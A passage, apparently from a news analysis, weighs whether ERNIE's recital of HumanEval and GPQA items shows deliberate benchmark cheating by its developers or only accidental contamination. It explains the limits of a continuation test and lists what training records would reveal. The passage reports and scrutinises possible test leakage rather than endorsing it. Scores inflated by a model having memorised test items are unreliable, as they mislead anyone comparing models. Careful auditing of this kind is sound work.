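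The choice of tests doesn't show whether the leak was deliberate either. OpenBookQA would have been a poor target for cheating, because the other models already scored 88 to 96% on it. ERNIE also recited no complete items from HellaSwag, PIQA or MATH-500. But HumanEval and GPQA are prominent tests on which a leak could help. The study's name for its adjusted score, "Anti-Hack", suggests deliberate manipulation, but the continuation test can only detect memorisation of the items. In an earlier audit, the same research group was more careful and stated that its measure "does not imply cheating".

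Neither Baidu nor Xiaomi appears to have replied publicly by early December 2026. Their records could show which datasets contained the test files, when those datasets were added to training and how many times the model trained on them. To establish intent, an investigator would also need to know whether the people who chose the data knew it contained the test files.
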